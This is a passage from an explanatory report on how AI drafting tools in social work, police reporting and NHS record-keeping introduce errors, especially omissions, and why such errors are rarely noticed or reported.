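A missing objection would be easier to overlook. In an invented example, a mother tells a social worker that she missed three appointments because her bus route had closed. The software's draft lists the missed appointments under "Cooperation with services" but leaves out her reason. Each statement in the draft is true, but a manager who reads it a year later concludes that the mother was uncooperative. The example shows how an explanation could be lost, but not that software makes the loss more likely, since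 a social worker writing from memory could also leave it out.

The institute's interviews cannot answer that question either, because the institute asked staff at 17 authorities about their experiences but did not compare AI-written files with older ones. The interviews also provide little evidence of how the mother would judge the file, though she would be best placed to notice the omission.

How closely social workers check the drafts seems to vary too. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Those who consider the tools very accurate presumably read the drafts less closely. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face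 professional or legal consequences for errors. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the institute considers current approaches to evaluating the tools "limited and light-touch".

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police officers who wear body cameras have an advantage over most doctors because they often have a recording of the encounter. Draft One, from the camera maker Axon, transcribes the audio and writes a report for the officer to edit and approve. Hundreds of US police departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

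In the clearest documented error, Draft One reversed a witness's statement. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026 on a test of the software on a past case. According to the draft, a person carrying a concealed gun had previously threatened a woman's life. But the officer who checked the footage reported that she had said there were "no threats or anything like that". In an active case, the error could have affected the charges.

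Fradella and White explain that this would be hard to undo because nearly all criminal convictions in the US come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account used to resolve a case. There may be no trial at which the woman could say that nobody had threatened her. Someone would have to watch the footage before the plea, and a defence lawyer who reads a clear, plausible report may see no reason to watch it.

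AI drafting could also weaken the officer's recollection as a separate source. Officers who write unaided have to work out what happened and in what order, and may include things the camera missed, such as a movement outside the frame or the reason for a suspicion. They can still add these details to an AI draft, but may simply approve it if it seems complete, and the report then agrees with the recording because it was generated from it.

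Courts also check an officer's testimony against the report. Suppose an officer approves an AI draft with a mistake, rereads it a year later before testifying, and repeats the mistake in good faith. The testimony would match the report, which would normally make both more believable. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, and it also exists when officers misremember something and write it down themselves.

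*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a related problem with AI transcripts of victims' calls and interviews. Officers will not remember a whole conversation, so they are unlikely to correct errors unless they listen to the audio again, which takes a lot of time. Transcription can also be less accurate when a victim is crying or has an unfamiliar accent. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried AI transcription for calls but has since stopped.

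The available studies measure accuracy less often than other outcomes. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which drafting software did not change how long reports took to complete. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to keep Draft One after a three-month trial. *From Weapons to Events* also notes that two US departments routinely used a system for analysing body-camera audio without assessing its accuracy.

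One comparison with human-written police reports favours AI-assisted ones. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a test in which the developers of another drafting system had 24 experts rate 113 pairs of reports without knowing which had been written with its help. The assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 versus 3.97) and coherence (4.05 versus 3.75). The other four scores differed by 0.13 or less.

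Better terminology and coherence help a prosecutor with many cases, and the Australian draft may have read well. But a report can also score higher for coherence because its author left out a witness's disagreement.

### How three errors came to light

An officer noticed the reversed witness statement because they had the footage and were looking for mistakes. In two NHS cases, finding the mistakes depended on other sources.

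Fortune (2025) reports that an appointment letter led a healthy man in his mid-twenties to worry briefly that he had diabetes. He assumed it was an administrative error. The next day, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and together they found AI-generated summaries in his notes. He later requested his full records and traced the diagnosis to an entry marked as "generated by Annie AI". He recognized the mistake from what he knew about his own health, but without the label he might have gone on blaming a clerk.

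In the second case, a patient was told they had demyelination, damage to the coating of nerves seen in multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe dropped the word "null", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The error is easy to demonstrate because the original result contradicts the scribe's version. If the doctor had only mentioned the finding aloud, there might have been no record to check the scribe's version against.

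Stanciuc also describes a summary that left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. This is a rare published example of an omission, and the patient could have noticed it because the instruction was for them to follow.

Some complaints are harder to trace to a cause. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient describes entering information into an online system that summarizes it with AI, and then finding several times that the GP had not seen it. The software may have left the information out of the summary, or the GP may not have read the summary properly. Comparing the original entry with the summary would show which.

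### Why most losses never become cases

An error becomes a published case only if someone reads the record, knows or suspects it is wrong, and tells someone else. Most known cases involve a false statement that a reader could see in the record. In an extreme example from Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the draft report included a claim that an officer had turned into a frog. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) argues that such an absurd error is relatively safe because nobody would approve the report.

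Suppose AI scribes insert 1,000 invented details into patients' records and leave out 1,000 equally serious ones. Patients notice one in ten of the inventions and one in a hundred of the omissions, and a tenth of those who notice tell a watchdog. The watchdog receives ten reports of inventions and one of an omission, although the two errors are equally common. These rates are made up, but any difference in how easily people notice the two kinds of error would skew the reports toward the kind they notice more easily.

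The people who find errors are not typical either. One patient told Healthwatch England that they had spotted a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary because they were a healthcare professional. Another, who has a communication disability, found that the AI-generated notes did not match what they had meant to say. That patient had a reason to check, but without a recording they would have only their own account as evidence of the error.

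Selection can also make AI look worse than it is, because reporters are more likely to cover a new technology that records a disease the patient doesn't have than a receptionist who misfiles a letter. Errors in NHS records were common before most GPs used AI scribes. In Healthwatch Redbridge's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025), 29% of patients who had noticed inaccuracies said that important medical history was missing, and 19% said that everything before a certain date was missing. Some of these gaps may not be real, because the NHS App shows only a summary of the GP record. Healthwatch England also heard from a patient whose AI-assisted clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones, and says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do.
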